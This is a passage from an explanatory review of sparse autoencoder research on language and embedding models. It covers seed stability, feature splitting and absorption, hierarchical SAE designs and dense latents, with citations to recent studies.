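To investigate these combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 dictionary directions of a large GPT-2 SAE. The second SAE reconstructed each direction from an average of four out of 2,304 *meta-latents*. It reconstructed the direction for Albert Einstein from meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. For Android, the phone operating system, it combined meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

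A language model that read descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the latent out of five candidates 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The meta-latents also pointed in much the same directions as the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Leask and colleagues conclude that a large SAE's latents are often not atomic, since their parts resemble the latents of a smaller SAE.

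The meta-latent experiments show convincingly that the latents' directions have shared parts, but not that the latents are nothing more than those parts. The meta-latents explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. The description "famous German scientist" also fits Max Planck, so whatever is specific to Einstein, apart from the initial, may lie in the other 45 percent. The multiple-choice test used random latents as the wrong answers, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough to choose correctly. A model might also store Einstein as a single feature whose direction is close to that of "scientist" because the two occur in similar texts. The second SAE would still split that feature into a few parts, because it has the same sparsity prior as the first.

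Leask and colleagues doubt that any single dictionary size is right and advise researchers to try several for each task. When they tested how well single latents predict labels, such as the sentiment of a review, no size was consistently best.

### Agreement between random seeds

If a model has one correct set of features and SAEs find it, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should learn the same latents. Early results were consistent with this. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to random seed, and Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94 percent of latents when they compared SAEs of equal size.

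In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found much less agreement between larger TopK SAEs. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Pythia 160M, 42 percent of 32,768 latents were shared, and for Llama 3 8B, 30 percent of about 131,000 were. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest partner in the other SAE was almost perpendicular to it. The absence of a latent for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, since training with another seed might have produced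 one.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of random seeds. It trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64, and measured how often each latent reappeared. About 52 percent of latents were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 95 percent of the other runs. About 10 percent were unstable, with a match in at most 5 percent.

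The unstable latents mattered less than the stable ones. They fired on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable latents. Deleting them barely changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many to compensate for how rarely they fired. Automatic descriptions more often linked unstable latents to fragments of words and stable latents to phrases.

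Stability also distinguishes trained models from random ones, unlike most of the scores that Heap and colleagues examined. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared. This is some of the better evidence that SAEs find structure a model has learned, not just structure in the text.

But a latent can be perfectly stable and still wrong, as the merged labrador latent described earlier would be. SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most stable in the study, with 81 percent of latents stable and 0.3 percent unstable at an L0 of 62, yet they explained less of the variance.

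Poor training explains only part of the disagreement. With ten times as much data, the share of unstable latents in the TopK SAEs fell from about 10 percent to 8 percent and then levelled off. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the unstable latents lie in regions where many sets of directions work equally well. They tested this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from any seed. The SAEs also found the plane, but divided it up differently each time, and a latent in it reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

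In GPT-2, the unstable latents from different runs did occupy much the same region. But this region spans roughly 60 percent of the layer's dimensions, far more than a plane would, so some overlap is to be expected. Gerasimov and colleagues say the mechanism could explain the instability but may not account for every unstable latent.

### A theory of basic units

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg defend the idea that models do have basic features. They start from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, which they adopt as a postulate. Every activation is exactly

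$$x = Az,$$

where the columns of $A$ are the directions of $M$ features and $z$ lists their strengths. At most $K$ strengths are above zero for any input and none is negative. The directions must also be distinct enough that no activation has two different descriptions with $K$ or fewer features.

They then prove a uniqueness theorem, which assumes that every combination of $K$ features occurs in some inputs, with strengths that vary freely. Under this assumption, a second dictionary that is also exact can't describe every activation with fewer than $K$ active latents per input. If it has fewer than $M$ latents in total, it must use at least $2K$ of them on some inputs. If it matches the original in both total latents and active latents per input, it is the same dictionary, perhaps in a different order. The theorem doesn't rule out exact dictionaries that are larger than the model's own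 and use $K$ or more latents per input.

The combined latents describe every coloured shape with one active latent instead of two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the shapes don't meet its condition. A shape is never red and blue at once, and red and circle always have the same strengths. Real text also falls far short of the condition, because there are about $10^{342}$ ways to choose 100 active features from 100,000, and many of these combinations make no sense. The theorem shows that basic units would be unique if inputs were varied enough, but not that any actual model's inputs are.

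Actual SAEs are probably too small to hold every feature, and they only approximate the activations. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the *recovery principle*. Number the features from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active. An SAE with $m$ latents, an L0 of $K$ and a nearly optimal error recovers feature $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C\,(p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots + p_M),$$

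where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. The sum on the right is the combined frequency of the features that don't fit into the dictionary. As the dictionary grows the sum shrinks, so the SAE recovers more features, starting with the most common. This principle needs less variety than the uniqueness theorem. Any two features must sometimes occur apart, and strengths must still vary freely.

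The guarantee is weak in practice. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features guaranteed grows only as the square root of the number of latents, $m$. Leaving aside the constant, an SAE with 4,096 latents is guaranteed to recover only 64 features. In simulations the SAEs recovered a much larger share, so they can probably recover more features than the theorem guarantees.

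A third theorem extends the principle to features that occur only together with a broader one, as "cat" and "dog" do with "pet". Peng and colleagues use this example to explain splitting. If the SAE has only one latent for pets, that latent learns a mixture of all three directions and fires on every pet. With two latents, the SAE learns pet-plus-cat and pet-plus-dog, and no latent fires on every pet. With three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately. Broad features that disappear as a dictionary grows should therefore come back when it grows further.

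Whether a separate "pet" latent returns depends on the assumption about strengths. If every strength is always 1, the two combined latents already reconstruct every pet perfectly, so adding a "pet" latent would not reduce the error. It would help only if the strengths vary separately. For example, one text might have "pet" at 1 and "cat" at 0.5, and another the reverse. Those two activations point in different directions, so a single pet-plus-cat latent can't fit both.

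### Three predictions and how they fared

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, mostly for search. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings of about 90 million texts, and raised $k$ from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew.

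The first prediction is that many latents of a small SAE have matches in every larger one. The table gives the percentage that do, counting a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. For comparison, the last column gives the percentage with a match in a Gemini SAE of the same size but a different seed.

| Latents in the SAE | Gemini, every larger SAE | Nemotron, every larger SAE | Gemini, same size, new seed |
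|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2 | 50.6 | 91.8 |
| 4,096 | 72.6 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| 32,768 | 48.5 | 38.9 | 54.5 |

About 70 percent of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs persisted through five doublings of dictionary size, which is hard to reconcile with the view that SAEs merely divide concepts more finely as they grow. K-means did do this on the same embeddings, with its groups becoming steadily smaller, but the larger SAEs kept about as many broad latents as the small ones and added narrow ones. More common latents were also more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

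Many latents still had no match. Size explains little of this for the Gemini SAE with 32,768 latents, because almost as many latents went unmatched in an SAE of the same size. At 512 latents, SAEs trained with different seeds agreed well, but only 59 percent of latents persisted as the dictionary grew, so the increase in size did change the dictionary. This fits Peng and colleagues' theory, which implies that very small SAEs learn mixtures. One latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE fired on the word "transform", on electrical transformers and on the Transformers toys and films. The largest SAE improved on this by splitting them into separate latents.

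A cosine similarity of 0.7 is also a lenient standard, because it allows directions to be 45 degrees apart. In the earlier example, "dog" was (1, 0) and the merged labrador latent pointed at (1, 1), which gives a similarity of 0.71. A broad feature could therefore count as persistent when only a narrow combination had survived. Peng and colleagues also matched latents by how similarly they fired across the texts. By that measure, persistence at 4,096 latents was 60 percent for Gemini and 66 percent for Nemotron. The labrador latent could narrowly pass even this test if half of all dogs were labradors.

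The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different data share the features that are common in both. For SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on five collections of texts, between 26 and 59 percent of latents matched from one collection to another. For principal components, the figure was at most 15 percent, with a median of 1 percent. Eight of the ten pairs of collections had some texts in common, which weakens the result. Principal components are also easy to beat, since each has to be perpendicular to all the others and a change in the data can turn many of them at once.

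Peng and colleagues compared their two models and found that about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in the largest SAEs fired in very similar ways. Shared latents could also reflect regularities in language that any network would pass on, as in the random models of Heap and colleagues. Peng and colleagues didn't repeat their tests on models with random weights.

The third prediction is that a large enough SAE has latents for both broad and narrow concepts. The test used three hierarchies with known categories: the first letters of words, cities grouped by country and continent, and the classification of living species. At every level of all three, the best single latents identified the categories most accurately in the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

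Some lost latents also returned in larger dictionaries. The latent for words beginning with "a" had broken up at 2,048 latents but returned at 131,072, where it fired on 93 to 100 percent of the words in each of the four groups. The narrower latents for "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as" were also present at that size.

But the larger SAEs also had more active latents per text. When Peng and colleagues set $k$ to 128 in the small SAEs too, the dip and recovery disappeared. In these cases, the loss of the broad latent seems to come more from too low an L0 than from the size of the dictionary. This agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that a low L0 makes latents mix features. A low L0 may also partly explain the combined latents that Leask and colleagues found, since their dictionaries grew 128-fold while the L0 stayed between 35 and 44.

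Raising the L0 can make latents less persistent and less stable. With $k$ at 128, persistence at 4,096 latents fell to 59 percent for Gemini and 64 percent for Nemotron. Gerasimov and colleagues found that increasing $k$ from 32 to 80 raised the share of unstable latents in GPT-2 from 5 to 12 percent, and Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend. The recovery principle also assumes that the L0 is correct, but nobody knows the correct L0 for a real model.

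It is also unclear whether the results carry over to the layers inside a language model, where most SAE research takes place. An embedding summarizes a finished text, whereas a language model's activations also encode grammar and information used to predict the next word. Peng and colleagues say the natural next step is to test those activations.

### Observations that would decide between the accounts

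If splitting comes only from dictionaries that are too small or too restricted, it should eventually stop. With a suitable L0, the latents of a 131,072-latent SAE would reappear in one with ten million, and the added latents would cover rarer concepts. If there are no basic units, the smaller SAE's latents would keep splitting. Peng and colleagues can't distinguish these outcomes at their largest dictionary size, because they use that SAE's latents as stand-ins for the basic features when they analyse the smaller ones.

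Another test is to compare SAEs trained from different random seeds. If their latents differ because training gets stuck, runs that reach a lower error should have more similar latents. If runs with equally low error still learn different latents that span the same region, the activations probably don't favor any particular directions there. A concept that varies continuously could produce the same pattern, because an SAE can cut a curve into any number of pieces. A model might well have basic units for some concepts and none for others, so results should be reported by region, not just as one percentage for the whole dictionary.

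Even complete agreement would not solve the labrador problem. If the strengths of "dog" and "labrador" always rise and fall together in text, two separate features and one merged feature fit the activations equally well, and no amount of data or increase in dictionary size can show which is right. A researcher can instead remove the supposed "dog" direction from the model's activations on texts about labradors and on texts about poodles. If the model then loses general information about dogs in both cases but keeps the information specific to each breed, it uses "dog" as a unit, whether or not a larger SAE has a latent for it.

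## Hierarchical and compositional concepts

Concepts can be related by *hierarchy*, in which one concept implies another, as "labrador" implies "dog", or by *composition*, in which concepts from different groups combine freely, as colours and shapes do. Both relations are common in human thought, and in both cases the sparsity penalty can favour a dictionary that doesn't match the model's features.

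### How a specific latent takes over from a general one

Suppose a model has a feature for words starting with S, present on 10 percent of inputs, and a feature for the word "short", present on 2 percent. Both are present whenever the word is "short". An SAE can learn one latent for each feature. Or, as with the merged labrador latent, its "short" latent can point along the sum of the two features' directions, and its S latent can stay off for that word.

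| Input | Share of inputs | Latents active if separate | Latents active if "short" carries S |
|---|---|---|---|
| "short" | 2% | S and "short" | "short" |
| Other words starting with S | 8% | S | S |
| Everything else | 90% | none | none |
| Average number active | | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Both dictionaries give the same reconstruction, so a penalty on active latents favours the second. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this effect *feature absorption*. It is easy to miss because the S latent still fires on all the other S words and its top examples look right.

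The saving equals the frequency of the specific feature, here 2 percent. A larger dictionary can do the same for "small", "seven" and other S words, and the S latent stops firing on each word that gets its own latent. If every S word eventually gets one, the S latent no longer fires at all, and the result is feature splitting.

Chanin and colleagues also proved that the L1 penalty rewards partial absorption, so training can get there gradually. Let $p$ and $c$ be the directions of the parent (S) and the child ("short"), perpendicular and of length 1, and let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The child latent's dictionary direction is $c + \delta p$. The parent latent's encoder subtracts $\delta$ times the child's direction, so on "short" it fires at $1-\delta$. The reconstruction is then

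$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c,$$

which is perfect for every $\delta$. The average penalty is $0.08 + 0.02\,(2-\delta)$, which falls steadily from 0.12 to 0.10. If the SAE's columns must have length 1, as in the labrador example, the penalty still falls, but only to about 0.108.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) appeared only alongside another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent, although it had enough latents for both. When the parent's strength varied, absorption was incomplete. With both features at full strength, the parent latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1, and it stopped firing when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, also showed absorption.

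### The first-letter test

To look for absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues chose a concept with exact labels, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a linear classifier, or *probe*, to predict the first letter from the activation on the new word, and looked for the SAE latents closest to the probe's directions. The SAEs were mostly Google DeepMind's public ones, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

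One SAE had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", even though a probe for S classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's as the first latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Deleting the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but deleting it had almost no effect when the researchers first removed the S component from its direction.

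This experiment rules out the possibility that the model doesn't represent the first letter of "short". The activation contained the S information and the model used it, but the SAE encoded it in another latent.

The *absorption rate* is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. A case counts only if all the main latents for the letter are inactive and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect when deleted. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser SAEs. They consider the measured rate an underestimate because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where absorption is spread across several latents.

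The original test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests, therefore replaced deletion with a measurement of how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. The new version works at any layer, but it no longer tests whether the model uses the information.

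First letters are an odd kind of hierarchy, since words starting with S have little else in common. But the proof doesn't depend on what the features mean, so it also applies to a hierarchy like dogs and labradors.

### When several children appear together

A text about fruit salad may mention apples, bananas and pears at once. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate what the sparsity penalty favours in such cases. Each fruit has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the direction all fruits share, $r_i$ is specific to one fruit and $\alpha$ is the strength of the specific part. If $k$ fruits are present, one latent per fruit gives perfect reconstruction at a cost of $\lambda k$. A single "fruit" latent costs only $\lambda$ but loses the specific parts, for an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is cheaper when

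$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two fruits and 0.31 for five. A single fruit has no threshold, because its own latent is as sparse as the "fruit" latent and more accurate. Zhang and colleagues also call their result absorption, although here the general latent replaces the specific ones.

A third option is to keep a "fruit" latent and add one latent for each fruit's specific part. This matches how the activations were built, but it needs $k+1$ active latents, always one more than using a single latent for each whole fruit, and it reconstructs no better. So the penalty never favours the true decomposition in this setting.

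In TopK SAEs trained on artificial data, the switch came within one active latent of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang and colleagues also measured whether the dictionaries of public SAEs for Pythia 160M matched the shared direction of a family of related nouns better than the directions of its members. In new families, this measure followed the predicted order, with absolute rank correlations of 0.61 at layer 6 and 0.91 at layer 11. But it defines the shared direction differently at each layer, and they developed it after finding that their preregistered test depended mostly on family size.

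### Red triangles

Composition produces a similar problem even when no concept implies another. In the earlier example of three colours and three shapes, the penalty is lower for nine combined latents with one active than for six separate latents with two active. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, the penalty is still lower for 1,000 combined latents with one active than for 30 separate latents with three active.

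One remedy is to penalize the size of the dictionary as well. Suppose the penalty is $c$ for each latent, applied once, plus $\lambda$ for each active latent on each input. Over $N$ inputs, the total penalty is $6c + 2\lambda N$ for the separate latents and $9c + \lambda N$ for the combined ones, so the combined ones have the lower penalty once $\lambda N$ exceeds $3c$. SAEs train on billions of activations, so $c$ would have to be enormous relative to $\lambda$ to make a difference.

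In practice, a limited dictionary size makes a sparse autoencoder less likely to learn a latent for a combination such as red triangles, because that latent can't represent anything else. A larger dictionary loosens this constraint. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why splitting, absorption and composition all get worse as dictionaries grow.

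Combined latents that share a concept have similar directions. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular, the "red triangle" direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with "red circle" and "blue triangle", whereas separate colour and shape latents have a similarity of 0. Bussmann and colleagues therefore use high similarity between latents as a sign of composition. As with the second-level SAE of Leask and colleagues, this sign is imperfect, because a model may give related features similar directions.

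Combined latents are readable, but locating or suppressing the model's representation of red requires finding every latent that includes it. Combined latents might also have contributed to the loss of noun latents when Bolik and colleagues added adjectives, though that experiment didn't isolate a cause.

### How models arrange parents and children

A better prior should reflect how models arrange related concepts. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied this in language models. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their findings that parent concepts and their children tend to occupy perpendicular subspaces, while concepts at the same level often form polytopes, shapes with flat sides such as triangles and pyramids. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of dogs. One feature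 indicates whether something is a dog, and a separate low-dimensional subspace contains a polytope whose corners are the breeds.

This arrangement partly supports the linear representation hypothesis, since "dog" has its own direction. But three breeds at the corners of a triangle share a plane, so their directions are far from perpendicular. Perpendicular parent and child directions are also weak evidence of hierarchy on their own, because most unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. They don't prevent absorption either, since it occurred in the four-feature experiment by Chanin and colleagues, where all the features were perpendicular.

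### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues changed the prior by putting the latents in order. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct each activation several times, first with a small set of latents and then with larger sets that include it. Their SAE for Gemma 2 2B used the first 2,048 latents, then 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and finally all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors:

$$\sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2,$$

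where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents.

This penalizes absorption. Suppose the S latent is in the smallest set and the "short" latent is in a later one. On the word "short", the smallest set can't reconstruct the child's direction, which leaves a squared error of 1. If the S latent is also inactive, the error is 2. This extra error of 1 appears in every set that contains the S latent but not the "short" latent.

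At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per first letter on average, instead of three. It was also better at removing one concept without affecting others, and about as interpretable in automated tests. But it explained 70 percent of the variance instead of 72, and took about 50 percent longer to train. These drawbacks are small, and the result shows that using sparse latents doesn't inevitably lead to absorption.

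Nesting protects a parent latent only if its child comes in a later set. It also favours the latents that most reduce error across all inputs, and these latents need not have general meanings. For example, a latent for commas could easily end up in an early set without being the parent of any other latent.

Nesting can also distort the directions. Suppose that every dog is a labrador, a poodle or a beagle, equally often, and that the three breed directions are perpendicular. If the smallest set has only a "dog" latent, its error is lowest when that latent points at the average dog, which includes a third of each breed's direction. The later latents then represent each breed's difference from the average, and these differences have pairwise cosine similarities of −0.5. This probably explains why Costa and colleagues found spurious negative overlaps between siblings when they trained a Matryoshka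 SAE on artificial data. Three directions with these similarities form a triangle, so a Matryoshka SAE could show breeds arranged in a triangle even if the model doesn't represent them that way.

Martin-Linares and Ling argue that the latents of Matryoshka SAEs are still redundant and vary between runs. They trained Matryoshka SAEs seven times, each time keeping the latents that mattered most to the model's predictions and fixing their encoder directions for the next run. They selected only 197 of about 65,000 latents in both of the last two runs.

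### Choosing latents one at a time

Costa and colleagues changed the encoder instead. Their SAE uses *matching pursuit*, an older algorithm that picks the dictionary direction that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder, which is always perpendicular to the direction just subtracted. If an activation is mostly "dog" with a weaker "labrador" part, the first step can remove "dog" and the second can find "labrador" in the remainder. This prior fits parent and child concepts with perpendicular directions, and it allows siblings to overlap.

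Costa and colleagues tested several sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on an artificial tree of 20 features, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parent features. The Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but distorted the siblings. Only the matching pursuit SAE recovered both the levels and the siblings, although it too failed when siblings overlapped strongly. On four image models, the matching pursuit SAE explained more variance than other SAEs at the same L0.

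Results on language were much less encouraging. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared several SAEs on GPT-2 small. Matching pursuit reconstructed activations best, but it did worse than an ordinary TopK SAE on absorption and splitting, and its latents were less interpretable.

One possible reason is that training rewards merged directions for saving steps. Suppose the dictionary contains $p$, $c$ and a merged direction halfway between them. For the activation $p + c$, $p$ and $c$ each give a reading of 1 and the merged direction gives 1.41, so matching pursuit picks the merged direction and finishes in one step. The algorithm does find the right features if the dictionary contains them and no merged ones. Costa and colleagues present the method as a way to study one kind of structure rather than as a better SAE in general, and they warn that it may work poorly for flat or categorical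 concepts.

### Building the tree into the SAE

Cao and colleagues built in the hierarchy more directly. In their Tree SAE, each latent below the top level has an assigned parent and can fire only if that parent fires. The loss again requires the upper levels to reconstruct the activation without the lower ones. During training, the algorithm moves inactive latents to parents that fire often or reconstruct badly.

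A child latent can't stop its assigned parent from firing, but the SAE might still place "short" under the wrong parent, or directly under the root, where it could absorb S. On GPT-2 small, absorption was about as low as in Matryoshka SAEs, and reconstruction was better. The main drawback was that more latents never fired.

Cao and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual way of detecting hierarchies, under which one latent counts as the parent of another if it is nearly always active when the other is. One latent with no clear meaning fired on 20 percent of tokens, so it counted as the parent of most other latents. Another fired on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but it counted as the parent of a latent that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", where the time latent was only weakly active.

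A second condition required the parent and child latents to both be among the five in the dictionary closest to the direction of a probe trained for the child's concept. Some pairs from the Tree SAE failed this condition, but they met it more often than pairs from other SAEs, partly because the Tree SAE's loss encourages parents to help reconstruct their children's concepts.

Muchane and colleagues designed H-SAE, an SAE with two levels. A top-level SAE represents general concepts, and each of its latents has a small SAE for more specific ones. A small SAE runs only when its parent latent is active, which saves a great deal of computation. The design copies the geometry that Park and colleagues described, but it produces two levels whether or not the model has them.

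### Testing the learned hierarchies

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six types of SAE on three image encoders: CLIP, DINOv2 and the one in Gemma 4 E2B. For every type except H-SAE, they inferred the hierarchy from which latents fired together on 500,000 images. They then used another 500,000 images to test whether child latents were more specific than their parents, whether siblings were similar, and whether parents and children fired together with consistent strengths.

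Surprisingly, about a third of an ordinary TopK SAE's latents on CLIP fitted into a hierarchy by meaning, with specific children and similar siblings. But when a parent was active, its children usually weren't. Most of the hierarchies had only two levels, except in a Matryoshka SAE that nests the number of active latents instead of the size of the dictionary, so it has to reconstruct an image first from a few latents and then from more. It had 1,147 latents at the third level or deeper, compared with 80 for TopK.

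H-SAE's parent and child latents fired together, as the design requires, but the hierarchy made little sense. Each of its 361 parents had exactly 16 children, and many of the children were less specific than their parents or had no clear meaning. Matching pursuit's latents fired together so rarely that the method found no hierarchy on CLIP.

In most of the SAEs, parents also tended to fire more weakly when their children fired more strongly. Grandien and colleagues call this *soft absorption*, and it resembles the partial absorption that Chanin and colleagues saw in artificial data. Matryoshka SAEs reduced complete absorption but not soft absorption. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent parents and children might be more useful than a sparser one without them. Similarly, some of the broad latents that Peng and colleagues lost in small dictionaries stayed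 intact at a higher L0.

These results have two main limitations. Grandien and colleagues inferred most of the hierarchies from latents firing together, which Cao and colleagues showed can produce false pairs. Grandien and colleagues also measured meaning with the encoders' own embeddings instead of human judgements.

### Does the hierarchy belong to the model?

Different SAEs found very different hierarchies in the same activations, so the method clearly shapes the result. The main trends were similar across the three encoders, and Grandien and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes mostly from how SAEs are trained. But the encoder matters too. One hierarchy from CLIP put swimming pools and billiard tables under a single "pool" latent. The SAE's prior gives no reason to link the two, but CLIP learned from images with captions, where both can be called "pool". The link probably comes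 from the model, even though a person sorting photographs would not make it.

A useful control would train the same SAEs on artificial activations with no hierarchy and count the parents and children they produce. H-SAE would produce its full set every time. The other methods might also produce some, because frequent latents overlap with rare ones by chance.

Interventions provide more direct evidence. In the "short" experiment, the S component of one latent accounted for nearly all of that latent's effect on spelling, so the model does use a shared S direction. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on families of nouns in Pythia 160M. Adding a family's shared direction to the activations made the model favour the name of the category, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. But the direction of an individual member worked just as well as the shared one. The model evidently uses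 that region of activation space to represent the family, but the experiment doesn't show whether it has a separate feature for "fruit" or only features for apples, bananas and pears that point in similar directions.

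## Signals active on most inputs and information that builds up over a text

Labradors and red triangles rarely come up, so a sparse code suits them even when an SAE divides them wrongly. The sparsity assumption fits badly with information that is present at every token or persists across many. Every token has a position in its sentence, and every next-token prediction has some degree of certainty. In a long document, the model also has to keep track of the topic, the speaker and earlier events for hundreds of tokens.

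### Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

A *dense latent* fires on a large share of inputs. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) set the cutoff at 10 percent of tokens. They mainly studied Google DeepMind's public JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which have about 16,000 latents per layer. The shares they report for layer 25 imply that about 105 latents there were dense. These latents make up only 0.6 percent of the dictionary, but they account for at least 10 of the latents active on each token, on average.

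Engineers have often treated dense latents as a training fault, and some have added penalties to remove them. This suspicion had some basis, since Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that loose sparsity settings produced dense solutions that were harder to interpret. A high L0 gives the axes more freedom to rotate, so density in such an SAE may come from the setting rather than the model. Dense latents in an SAE with a tight setting are harder to dismiss as artifacts, because a latent that fires on half of all tokens adds 0.5 to the average L0, and training keeps it only if it reduces the error enough to justify that increase.

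Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents depend on the model's activations. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25, then removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations. A new SAE trained on what was left had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still had plenty of dense latents. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

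No new dense latents appeared after the removal, so something in the activations, not SAE training alone, must cause them. But that cause need not be a dense feature. Suppose 20 independent features with similar directions are each present on 2 percent of tokens, and the SAE represents them all with one latent. That latent would fire on about a third of tokens. Removing its direction would also remove most of what the 20 features share, so no dense latent would come back. Sun and colleagues accept that some dense latents may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. They say others may be mixtures of the true dense directions, since dense latents fire together so often that many sets of axes could represent them.

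### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

Many dense latents have a partner that points in nearly the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues measured this by multiplying the cosine similarity of two latents' encoder directions by that of their decoder directions, which gives 1 for a perfectly opposite pair. Most latents that fired on more than 30 percent of tokens had a partner with a score above 0.9. The same pattern appeared in TopK SAEs and in GPT-2.

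The two latents in a pair represent positions along a single line. Latents can't be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a variable that can be above or below the decoder's constant term. Dorrell attributes the pairs to the L1 objective, using simplified data that all lie along one line.

For example, suppose every sentence has five tokens and a model stores a token's position as a value from 1 to 5 along one direction. If the decoder's constant is 0, a single latent has to fire at strengths 1 to 5, for an average penalty of 3. If the constant is 3, one latent covers positions 4 and 5, the opposite latent covers positions 1 and 2, and the average penalty falls to 1.2. The penalty is lowest when the constant equals the variable's median. A variable that is absent more than half the time has a median of zero and needs only one latent, while one that is present more than half the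 time gets two, neither of which fires on more than half the tokens.

A variable that is always present can look like two latents that are each active only some of the time. Someone who labels them "early in the sentence" and "late in the sentence" may not realize that they represent two ends of the same scale.

However, the L1 explanation is incomplete. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs produce pairs too, although they don't penalize how strongly a latent fires. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) also lists latents that fire on more than 90 percent of tokens, which the L1 explanation doesn't predict.

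### What dense latents track

Sun and colleagues used automatic tests to sort dense latents into six kinds.

| Kind | What its activity follows |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| Context-binding | One of the main ideas in the current text |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
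| Nullspace | Directions that barely affect which token comes next |
| Principal component | The direction along which activations vary most |

Sentence-position and meaningful-word latents were mostly in early layers, context-binding latents in the middle, and alphabet latents at the end. The number of dense latents rose in the last two layers. Together, the six kinds account for less than half of the dense latents, so the paper's title is somewhat stronger than the evidence justifies.

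Nullspace latents affect how certain the model is, even though their directions contribute almost nothing to the score of any token. This happens because the model rescales each activation to a standard length before it computes the scores. If an activation has a component of 3 that affects the scores and a nullspace component of 4, its length is 5, and rescaling it to length 1 reduces the first component to 0.6. Without the nullspace component, it would be 1. A large nullspace component therefore shrinks the differences between scores and makes the model less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed the direction of one pair of nullspace latents, Gemma's predictions became more certain, and the effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed.

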